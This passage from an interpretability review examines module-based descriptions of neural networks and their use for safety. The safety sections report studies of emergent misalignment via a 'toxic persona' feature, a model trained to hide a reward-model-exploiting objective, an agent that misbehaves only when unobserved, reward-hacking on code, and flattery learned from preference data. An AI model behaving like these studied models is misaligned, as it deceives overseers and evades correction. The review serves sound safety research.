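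An F1 of 0.473 is far from a complete description, and step 3 labels the clusters using the correct answer, which a researcher studying a real network wouldn't have. Still, this is a much stronger test than asking whether the clusters look sensible. Interventions on the activations also supported the result. On the tree, Zhou and colleagues replaced the part of the first hidden layer that represents one of the four lowest intermediate values, then checked whether the output changed as the true function predicts. The agreement (R², where 1 is perfect) averaged 0.56, compared with 0.36 for ordinary networks and 0.59 for networks given the correct wiring.

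The method often did not reduce accuracy. Averaged over different amounts of training data, its error was 20% lower than an ordinary dense network's on the tree and 56% lower on four independent two-input functions. Its error was also lower than that of brain-inspired modular training on all five kinds of structured function in the main comparison. But a dense network was better at a single function that combined all eight inputs, so the method seems to help when a task is made up of small parts. Training took 1.32 times as long as for a dense network on the main artificial tasks. Zhou and colleagues have not yet tried the method on transformers.

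### Making the weights sparse

The work closest to language models is *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, which trains for sparsity rather than modularity. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero, so each neuron has only a few connections.

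Gao and colleagues measured interpretability by the size of the circuits for 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts that kept the error below a fixed limit, with every other part held at its average activation, and then counted the connections. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in a dense model with the same overall prediction error. Removing only the circuit's parts severely harmed performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

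The circuit for closing strings has only nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single from double ones. An attention head uses the first to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. In another circuit, the model estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. From this, the researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. Long lists did cause mistakes, both in this model and in dense models of similar ability. Predicting a new failure correctly is good evidence that they understood the circuit. However, they chose three circuits that looked simple, and each took about a day of work.

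A small circuit isn't necessarily a separate module. The four main components of the string-closing circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, 32 of which are not part of the circuit. Two tasks could also both have small circuits and still share many parts.

Sparsity may instead make individual parts easier to understand, which would reduce the need for modules. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained one at a time, far more than in dense models. A complete weight-by-weight description could still be extremely long.

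Sparsity severely limits capability. At a fixed size, sparser models have smaller circuits but predict text less well. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improves both circuit size and prediction, but Gao and colleagues struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and think these models are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. The 16-fold comparison is between two models with the same prediction error, but it doesn't control for the computation needed to reach that error.

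To apply the method to existing models, Gao and colleagues train a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations before each attention and MLP layer. Training pushes the combined system to match the dense model's predictions even when the sparse model does part of the computation. The results are preliminary, and an explanation obtained this way is only as reliable as the match between the two models.

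## When is a description by modules good enough?

A description by groups can replace a description by single units only if it predicts the network's outputs, predicts how they change when someone intervenes inside the network, and needs little information about the inside of each group. A table of inputs and outputs meets only the first condition, while a full list of the weights meets the first two but is as long as the network itself.

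### Strong links inside groups, weak links between them

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) explains when a system can be described by its groups instead of their parts. Simon called a system nearly decomposable if its parts interact strongly within groups and only weakly between them. His example is a building with perfect outer insulation, good insulation between rooms, and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. In the short run, each room's temperature changes almost independently of the others. In the long run, each room depends on the others only in aggregate, so one thermometer per room is enough.

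Suppose room A has cubicles A1 and A2, and room B has B1 and B2. At each step, a cubicle's new temperature is 58% of its own old temperature, plus 40% of its neighbour's in the same room, plus 1% of each cubicle's in the other room. A1, A2, B1 and B2 start at 30, 20, 10 and 0 degrees. The table compares the true temperature of A1 with two simplified descriptions. One ignores the links between rooms and lets each cubicle keep 60% of its own temperature. The other tracks only each room's average.

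| Steps | A1, true | A1, ignoring room B | Average of room A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 25.0 |
| 1 | 25.5 | 26.0 | 24.6 |
| 3 | 23.9 | 25.0 | 23.8 |
| 10 | 21.6 | 25.0 | 21.6 |
| 50 | 16.3 | 25.0 | 16.3 |

Ignoring room B causes an error of half a degree after one step but almost nine degrees after 50, because the small effects add up. The room average is a poor estimate of A1 at first but an excellent one after three steps. The averages follow a simple rule of their own, in which A becomes 0.98A + 0.02B.

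The average works because differences inside a room shrink to 18% of their size at each step. Strong connections within a group of neurons don't guarantee this. They can preserve every detail of the group's input, and later layers may use those details. A low n-cut therefore doesn't by itself justify replacing a cluster with a single number.

The build-up of small effects applies more directly to networks. Suppose a group of neurons runs from input to output and takes 2% of its signal from other groups at each layer. After 12 layers, 78% of its signal has stayed inside the group. If the outside share is 67%, as it was for the connection weights of Filan and colleagues' most convincing perceptrons, only about 1% has stayed inside after four layers. This comparison is rough, because weights don't measure signals and those clusters need not span every layer. But it shows why a cluster can be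 more separate than clusters found after shuffling the network's weights and still be useless to study on its own.

*Simon on complexity* (2013), a commentary on the paper, points out that nonlinearity makes the problem worse because it can turn small differences into large ones. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(100x − 99) outputs 0 when x is 0.99 and 2 when x is 1.01, so a tiny influence from another group can switch it on. But when x is 0.5, small influences leave the output at 0, so nonlinearity can also protect a group. A language model that writes a long answer also takes its own words as input, which turns a short chain of layers into a very long one.

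Simon acknowledged that very few conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, but thought many natural ones are. He argued that complex systems form much faster from stable parts. In his parable, one watchmaker builds a 1,000-part watch from stable subassemblies, while another has to start again after every interruption. The first needs about a four-thousandth of the time. Training adjusts all of a network's weights together, so this reason for expecting modules may not apply to neural networks.

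He also made an exception for hubs. In an economy, consumption has strong links to most other sectors, so it needs a separate description. The J-space that Gurnee and colleagues found in Claude models might need one too.

### Testing a description by intervening

Near-decomposability explains why groups might be enough, but researchers also need a test for a particular description. Causal abstraction provides one. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, compare a network L with a much smaller algorithm H. An alignment assigns each variable in H its own set of units in L, with no overlaps, and a function that converts the units' activations into the variable's value. It ignores any units left over. If τ translates the network's state into the algorithm's state, and ω translates interventions i in the same way, the algorithm is an exact abstraction when

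τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm with it.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a network small enough to check by hand. It takes four inputs that are each 0 or 1, and answers "yes" if x₁ and x₂ match and x₃ and x₄ match, or if neither pair matches. Its first hidden layer is

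h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃).

With d₁ = h₁ + h₂ and d₂ = h₃ + h₄, the remaining layers compute

y = ReLU(|d₁ − d₂| − 0.99(d₁ + d₂)).

The answer is "yes" when y is 0 and "no" when y is positive. The proposed algorithm has one variable for whether the first pair matches, another for whether the second pair matches, and an output for whether the two variables agree. The alignment assigns h₁ and h₂ to the first variable, which counts as "match" when h₁ and h₂ are equal, and assigns h₃ and h₄ to the second variable in the same way.

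An interchange intervention runs the network on one input while setting some units to the activations they have on another. Suppose the base input is (0, 0, 1, 1), where both pairs match and the answer is "yes". On the source input (1, 0, 0, 0), h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0. Copying these two values into the base run gives y = 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, so the answer becomes "no". The algorithm also answers "no", because now only the second pair counts as a match.

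Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Here, IIA is 100% across all 256 combinations of base and source.

A rival algorithm compares x₁ with x₃ and x₂ with x₄. It gives the right answer on all 16 inputs, because the answer depends only on whether the number of ones is even. Behaviour alone therefore can't distinguish the two algorithms, but interventions can. If we assign h₁ and h₂ to the rival's first comparison, the swap above should change nothing under the rival algorithm, because x₁ differs from x₃ in both the base and the source. In fact the swap changes the network's answer, and over all 256 combinations of base and source, the rival agrees with the network only half the time.

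The example also meets the requirement of needing little information. The pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both mean "no match", and swapping them never changes the answer. Researchers have rarely tested supernodes this way.

IIA is useful because exact abstraction is too strict for most real networks, but a high score can mislead. If most swaps leave the correct answer unchanged, an algorithm that ignores them will score well. The score is also an average, so it can hide rare cases where the description fails completely. For large models, researchers estimate the score from a sample of swaps. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) studies how to test such causal claims so that the statistics stay valid whenever the researcher stops sampling.

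### A flexible map can fit almost anything

In a larger network, a variable may lie along a direction that mixes many neurons. Researchers therefore apply an invertible map to the activations before making the swap, then map the result back. Distributed alignment search trains a rotation to make the network agree as closely as possible with the algorithm. This resembles how Saha and colleagues searched for separate subspaces, except that the researcher has to propose an algorithm instead of two functions.

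*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions and without a limit on the map, any algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it. The main assumption is that no two inputs give the same activations in a layer. The activations then identify the input, and a sufficiently complicated map can look up what the algorithm's variable should be. The tiny network doesn't meet this assumption. Its first hidden layer is all zeros for both (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0), so no map can recover from it whether x₁ equals x₃.

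The problem also appears in practice. Sutter and colleagues gave Pythia language models sentences to complete. In one, Juana and Kristi find something and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable for the order of the names. With a flexible nonlinear map, IIA reached 100% even when the models had random weights and couldn't do the task at all. On the task of comparing two pairs, the method scored over 80% in a randomly initialised perceptron. An algorithm that simply copied the first input, however, stayed at about 50%, apparently because the map was still not flexible enough.

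One response is to require that the map work on new kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on some names and tested it on others, it failed, which is a good reason to doubt that it had found the proposed variable. But their maps did work on new examples of the kind they were trained on, so an ordinary test set isn't strict enough. Geiger, Harding and Icard similarly argue that one should study these questions in connection with generalisation and prediction.

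Another reply is to allow only rotations or other linear maps. In the largest Pythia model tested, the score for linear maps rose as the model learned the task, whereas the flexible map scored well throughout. Sutter and colleagues find this restriction intuitively appealing but can't justify it formally. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy.

*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that rotations can also fit spurious features. Suppose the output depends on neuron u, while neuron v carries related information but has no effect on the output. A rotation can pick the direction halfway between them. If (u, v) is (0, 0) in the base run and (0, 2) in the source run, swapping in the source's value along this direction produces (1, 1). This changes u even though it was 0 in both runs, so v appears to affect the output.

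A simple map is therefore necessary but not sufficient. The map is part of the description, so a description that needs a large second network to translate it doesn't simplify anything. Random networks are a useful control here too. Even a correct algorithm may have several valid alignments, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes. Location also matters in a description by modules, but *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show where in the network each variable is.

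### Where to start looking

Researchers disagree about whether to start with features, high-level concepts or a practical task. In *Interpretability Dreams*, an essay in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, Olah (2023) argues for starting with features. He calls mechanistic interpretability a "microscopic" theory, meant as a foundation for studying larger structures in a field where researchers easily mislead themselves. Most of his examples of larger structures come from image models, including feature families such as detectors for the same curve at different angles. He expects similar structures in language models but thinks superposition hides them.

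The argument is that groups formed from the wrong units, such as polysemantic neurons, will also be wrong. Someone who understands the features can also notice when an appealing high-level explanation is false, as with two "Texas" features that promote different cities.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, would start from high-level representations instead. They say the bottom-up programme has given little insight into AI behaviour despite years of effort, and they blame a flawed foundational assumption. Their approach has plenty of precedent in science. Meteorologists forecast the weather from pressure and temperature without tracking molecules. Geiger and colleagues also compare deep networks to the weather and the economy. In Simon's building, the cubicle readings soon become unnecessary. If networks work like this, cataloguing millions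 of features before studying their combined behaviour wastes effort.

The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether the details inside groups matter, which interventions can test. If swapping one internal state of a group for another that supposedly means the same thing usually leaves the output unchanged, starting with a high-level description makes sense. As with learned masks, though, researchers can test only the concepts they think of, and with a flexible map those concepts may seem to be present anywhere. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, responds to the sceptics by pointing to rapid technical progress and a growing number of successes. Potts helped develop causal abstraction, which begins with a high-level hypothesis, so defending interpretability doesn't commit anyone to starting with features.

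Google DeepMind's interpretability team takes a third position in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in late 2025. The team recommends choosing a measurable task related to a real problem, trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting or reading the model's written reasoning, and using more complex methods only when these fail. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cites Anthropic's work on whether Claude recognises that it is being tested, where simple steering of the activations worked better than complex methods. Nanda also defended partial understanding in a podcast interview with Wiblin, arguing that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would still be useful, provided that other techniques fill the gaps.

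On this view, a description by modules is good enough if it helps with the task more than a simpler method would. This is a good standard because many methods in this field have been compared only with random groups. But a description that works for the wrong reason can also meet it. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post, argues that researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving the metric. A reader commenting on the *Pragmatic Vision* post objects that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories. The team allows research driven by curiosity but wants it to have a time limit and to end with a test on a practical task.

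All three strategies still require the researcher to decide what the parts of a network are. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) treats this as unsolved. Its 29 contributors include Nanda, Geiger and several people from Anthropic. According to the review, sparse autoencoders leave some of the activations unexplained, are expensive to train for large models, usually assume that features are linear directions, and don't explain how features are arranged. Starting with a concept removes the need to learn a dictionary, but the researcher still has to choose a map, which brings back the assumption about linear directions.

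## Can module descriptions answer safety questions?

Safety questions differ in how complete a description they need. A developer may ask what a round of training changed in a model, what drives an observed bad behaviour, or how to remove a dangerous capability without wider harm. A partial description can answer these questions, because researchers can test the answer by retraining the model or switching off part of it. Confirming that a model isn't secretly pursuing a goal requires a complete description, because the goal could be in any part left out.

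### What did training teach the model?

Developers shape a language model's behaviour mainly in post-training, which follows the initial training on large amounts of text. One common method uses a preference dataset, in which each prompt has a preferred answer and a rejected one, to train the model to favour the preferred kind. Nobody reads all the answers, so the model can learn things from the data that the developers never intended.

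In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used groups of SAE features to predict these lessons before training. They studied Dolci, an open dataset of about 260,000 pairs of answers, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Their SAE has about 65,000 features. For each pair of features, they calculated the mutual information, which measures how much one feature's presence in a text reveals about the other's. They kept the strongest 1% of these links, ran the Leiden algorithm on the resulting graph, and dropped groups of fewer than four features, which left 814 clusters.

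They then sorted the pairs of answers into 512 topics, according to which clusters were active in either answer. The sorting ignored which answer was preferred, so that the later test wouldn't partly reproduce the sorting rule. For each pair, they counted a cluster's features in the preferred answer, subtracted the count for the rejected answer, and divided by the size of the cluster. If six of a cluster's ten features appear in the preferred answer and two in the rejected one, the score is 0.4. If the average score is 0.4 on one topic and 0.1 on all the others, training will probably strengthen those features on that topic. Comparing topics removes general effects, such as preferred answers being longer.

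Most worryingly, many pairs rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Bhalla and colleagues trained the model on the dataset and compared its answers before and after. The predicted changes in the feature clusters closely matched the actual changes, with an R² of 0.9. After training, the model also refused fewer harmful requests on standard safety tests, as did the other three models they tested, which had up to 70 billion parameters. The safety tests are especially good evidence because they don't depend on the SAE or the clusters. However, the researchers didn't compare the clusters with single features or random groups, so the results show that the clusters are useful but not that clustering was necessary.

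Bhalla and colleagues also kept only effects that had the same direction in both halves of the data. Pure noise would pass this check half the time, so they ranked the results by the smaller of the two effects. But they split the data by odd and even rows, so examples made from the same template could appear in both halves.

A second search looked for behaviours the model learns only for certain prompts. It used k-means to cluster the features in the prompts separately from the features that differ between the two answers. It found pairs that trained the model to flatter people who had speculative physics theories, write questionable fan fiction, recognise well-known test questions, and add links, almost always invented, to answers on sensitive topics. All four behaviours became more common after training, but predictions from this search were less accurate overall, with an R² of 0.58. Many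 prompt clusters cover only about 0.1% of the data, which may be too little to change the model noticeably.

Bhalla and colleagues found the four unwanted behaviours more easily than they could prevent the model from learning them. They tried several methods of prevention, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. After they removed the fan fiction examples they could identify, training still increased that behaviour somewhat. They found a much larger set of similar examples in an earlier stage of training, and suspect that related material in the preference data strengthened what the model had already learned in that stage.

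Behaviours can also be hard to separate. When the researchers tried to reduce one kind of formatting, such as bold text, the model often used fewer tables and emojis too. Methods based on SAE features affected other formatting less, but they also reduced the targeted formatting less. One likely reason is that the SAE had split bold text into several features (feature splitting), and the method used only some of them. A complete group of bold-text features might work better, as long as it isn't so broad that it covers style in general.

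### What drives a bad behaviour?

Fine-tuning, or further training on a small dataset, can change a model's behavior far beyond the subject of that dataset. After fine-tuning on computer code with security flaws, OpenAI's GPT-4o also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect by fine-tuning models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and then looked for its cause (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025).

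The researchers used an SAE with 2.1 million features. They compared each feature's average activity on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 features that had increased most. They then strengthened each of these in the original model to see which ones made its answers malicious. Suppressing the ten features with the strongest effects reduced malicious answers in the fine-tuned models, which is further causal evidence that these features contribute to the behavior.

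The most effective feature is usually active on speech by morally questionable characters, and Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. They suggest that a model learns many kinds of character from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a character who would give such advice, along with that character's other habits. After training on bad advice, some models that write out their reasoning sometimes mentioned adopting a "bad boy" persona, which supports this explanation.

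These results came from single features, not clusters. Several of the ten features concern sarcasm, and their directions are more similar than those of random features, so a clustering algorithm might well group them together. But strengthening the toxic persona feature produced more recommendations of illegal acts without more factual errors, while strengthening a satire feature did produce factual errors. A single "misaligned persona" group would hide this difference.

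The toxic persona feature also separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the main set of fine-tuned models. However, the researchers had used nine of the misaligned models to rank the features, so this was not a fully independent test. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) provide more independent support in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They found similar features in four open models. When they strengthened a single feature in an aligned model, up to 62% of its answers became misaligned. Changing single features in misaligned models brought the rate of misaligned answers close to normal. The web documents most associated with these features contained recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful acts.

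### Confining a capability so that it can be removed

Developers can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data, but labelling so much text is expensive, and useful documents may contain some of the same knowledge. They can also try to erase the knowledge after training, but a little further training often restores it. Or they can confine the knowledge to chosen parts of the network from the start and delete those parts later.

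Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this by controlling which parts learn from which data. Training normally uses gradients to adjust every weight that contributed to an error. Gradient routing blocks some of these adjustments, depending on the example. For an activation a, the method computes

x = m·a + (1 − m)·stop(a),

where stop keeps the value of a but prevents any learning through it. The result x always equals a, so the network's output doesn't change. If m is 1, the weights that produced a can learn from the example, and if m is 0, they can't learn through this activation.

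In one test, a network compressed images of digits into 32 numbers and then rebuilt them. Cloud and colleagues routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and the digits 5 to 9 to the last 16. A separate decoder given only the last 16 numbers could rebuild 5 to 9 but produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. The division was clean, though the researchers also had to penalise large values in the 32 numbers to encourage it.

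The method can work even when many relevant examples have no label. Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to one coordinate of a language model's residual stream, and words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" also became associated with that coordinate. They call this absorption. Once a region contains features useful for a subject, the model also uses them on related, unlabelled text, so it is less likely to learn the same features elsewhere.

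They then tried to remove virology from a model with 700 million parameters. They routed 20 virology-related words to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers and deleted those neurons after training. The table shows how much prediction error rose on hazard-related biology and on general web text, both immediately after deletion and after brief further training on general text and a little biology.

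| Text | After deletion | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard-related biology | +1.687 | +0.182 |
| The same, ignoring the 20 routed words | +1.638 | +0.171 |
| General web text | +1.939 | +0.032 |

Deleting the neurons initially harmed the model's performance on general text even more than on biology. The damage became selective only after further training had repaired most of the general harm. The model was then clearly worse at biology, including on words the researchers hadn't routed, which supports absorption. But this experiment doesn't show that the neurons were a separate virology module from the beginning.

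*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), from the Anthropic Fellows Program and Anthropic, improves on this method with two rules. During training on text labelled as dangerous, only the dedicated weights may change. During training on text labelled as safe, those weights are switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Unlabelled text trains the whole model normally.

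Shilov and colleagues tested this on a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, using biology as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In each layer, they dedicated one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons to biology. After they deleted these parts, the model was worse at biology than a model trained without the biology articles, and worse than one trained without the medicine, chemistry and environmental science articles as well. Yet it predicted text on those three related subjects better than the more strictly filtered model did. This is much better evidence of selective removal than the virology experiment. The method needed about 5 or 6% more computation to reach the same performance on general subjects.

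The knowledge was also hard to restore. With further training on a mixture of biology and other text, the model needed 350 steps to match an ordinary model's performance on biology. A model trained with the stricter filter also needed 350 steps, one with the weaker filter needed 325, and one that had its biology knowledge erased after training by a standard method needed only 50. Some of the first model's resistance to relearning may come from its slightly lower general ability. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models of equal general ability, its later progress matched that of the model with the weaker filter.

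Confinement can fail if unlabeled dangerous text trains the rest of the network. To measure this leakage, Shilov and colleagues trained a smaller model on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. In one test, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of Spanish, or 0.7% of the unlabeled amount. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. But these models are tiny by current standards, and prediction error doesn't directly measure whether a model can do something dangerous.

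Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extend the idea to several removable modules and to models of up to 5 billion parameters. They add small MLPs alongside the main one in each layer, so the layer's output is

h_out = Σ m_i E_i(h_in),

where E_i is the ith MLP and m_i is 1 if it is switched on and 0 if it is off. The main MLP is always on. A developer could therefore give most users a model without the virology module and switch the module on for an approved laboratory.

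They first tried this on children's stories, with four topics assigned to modules. They scored performance as the share of an ordinary model's training that would give the same prediction error. With a topic's module on, the score on that topic averaged 95%, compared with 96% for models trained on filtered data. With its module off, one topic scored 61%, compared with 65% for filtering. The results across topics look much like a double dissociation, but 61% is far from zero, presumably because general knowledge of stories helps with every topic. Neither removing a module nor filtering the data removes what the model can work out from the rest of its knowledge.

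A larger test used virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp as its subjects. Roland and colleagues report that their method again closely matched data filtering, and that the removed capabilities were harder to restore than after a standard erasure method. As models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the loss of ability increased on removed subjects but stayed small on the others. Training one model with removable modules took about a fifth as much compute as training five filtered models. The tests of whether capabilities could be restored allowed only limited retraining, and Roland and colleagues expect that much more retraining would partly restore them, as it does in filtered models.

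These are the most convincing modules for a safety purpose, but researchers imposed them during training rather than finding them in an ordinary network. Unlike the clusters that Golechha and colleagues imposed, these modules specialise, probably because gradient routing assigns particular data to each module. But developers have to choose the dangerous subjects before training, so the method can't remove a capability nobody expected, and it offers little help with models that already exist.

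### Looking for a hidden aim

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a March 2025 Anthropic paper by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, tested whether investigators could find a model's hidden aim. The researchers trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models would rate highly. Reward models score a model's answers during training, and they make errors that another model can exploit. Four teams then investigated the trained model without knowing its aim. Three found it, using SAEs, tests of the model's behaviour and searches of its training data. The fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, failed.

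The SAE work in this experiment used single features and the texts that activate them, not a map of modules. The SAEs' contribution is hard to judge because the successful teams could also search the training data, which contained documents about the errors the model had learned to exploit. The result is good evidence that investigators can find a hidden aim when one is present, but it doesn't show that they could rule one out in another model by searching and finding nothing.

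Wang and colleagues say their investigation was relatively easy too. They already knew about the bad behaviour, could produce it without much searching, and had a grading model that recognised it. They also compared the model before and after a short round of fine-tuning, so the change they were looking for was likely to be among the largest. Investigators looking for a hidden aim might have none of these advantages. The aim could develop gradually over a long training process, with no earlier version of the model known to be free of it.

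Another approach is to give an unwanted aim its own module during training. Cloud and colleagues tried this in a simple game where an agent could walk to a diamond, which was wanted, or a ghost, which was not. In some rounds, the training system could see which one the agent reached, and the agent could tell that it was being observed. With ordinary rewards, the agent learned to avoid ghosts when observed and to visit nearby ones when unobserved. Cloud and colleagues instead used the observed rounds to train one module for diamonds and another for ghosts. With only the diamond module in use, the agent mostly went to diamonds even when unobserved. With 5% of squares observed, this method worked about as well as the others did with six times as much observation.

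This is encouraging because the separation extended to rounds where the training system couldn't observe what the agent did. But the researchers knew both aims in advance and could label examples of each. The method also assumes that the agent still behaves sensibly when one module is missing, and Cloud and colleagues say this isn't true in general.

### Behaviours that occur once in 10,000 inputs

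Suppose a model behaves badly on one input in 10,000. A description could predict its behaviour correctly on 99.99% of inputs and still miss the bad behaviour every time. If the model answers a million questions, it will behave badly about 100 times.

Testing on randomly chosen inputs has the same problem. A sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of including one case. A 95% chance requires about 30,000 inputs, assuming the test inputs resemble those the model will receive in use. If the behaviour depends on a situation that never occurs in the tests, a larger sample won't help.

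Sorting features and examples into groups can make rare behaviours even harder to see. In the first of their two searches, Bhalla and colleagues dropped the smallest feature clusters and set aside the 5% of answer pairs with the least feature activity. These are sensible ways to reduce noise, but they could also remove a rare behaviour. In a dataset of 260,000 pairs, a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 would appear in about 26. Topics contain 482 pairs on average, so even if all 26 were in one topic of average size, they would make up only about 5% of it. If those pairs had the highest possible score of 1 and the others scored 0, the topic's average score would be about 0.05.

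A better average score won't necessarily solve this, because researchers can raise it just by explaining frequent behaviours in more detail. To support a claim that a model has no hidden aim, they need either to bound what the unexplained part could do or to search for the worst cases. The parameter decomposition described earlier failed such a search.

A coarse map can still be useful for deciding where to look more closely. Suppose a bad behaviour occurs on one in 10,000 inputs, and the map flags 1% of inputs as suspicious, including 80% of the bad cases. One in 125 flagged inputs then shows the behaviour, so investigators would need to examine only about 370 of them for a 95% chance of finding a case. The map doesn't have to explain the behaviour, since a person or a more detailed method can do that afterwards.

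Some evidence suggests that internal signals can provide this kind of warning. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad examples in different proportions. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, although the model still scored zero on their test for malicious answers. Bad answers appeared in that test only when the share of bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model also scored zero on the main test but was more deceptive in others. An aim may therefore be detectable on many inputs even if it rarely affects the answer.

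Investigators may not need to know the bad behaviour in advance to find such a feature. When Wang and colleagues ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without the prompts that reveal misalignment, the toxic persona feature and three features for sarcasm were among the top 100, which is few enough for a person to read through. Recognising which features matter is harder, and the researchers don't know how well the method would work without a known behaviour to test against.

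If investigators find nothing in the flagged inputs, the bad cases may be among the other 99%. An empty search is stronger evidence of safety when the map would flag a larger share of bad cases, but nobody knows that share for a behaviour they haven't yet seen. Researchers could estimate it by training many different rare behaviours into models and counting how often the map leads investigators to them. But behaviours that develop naturally may look different inside a model from ones researchers train in.
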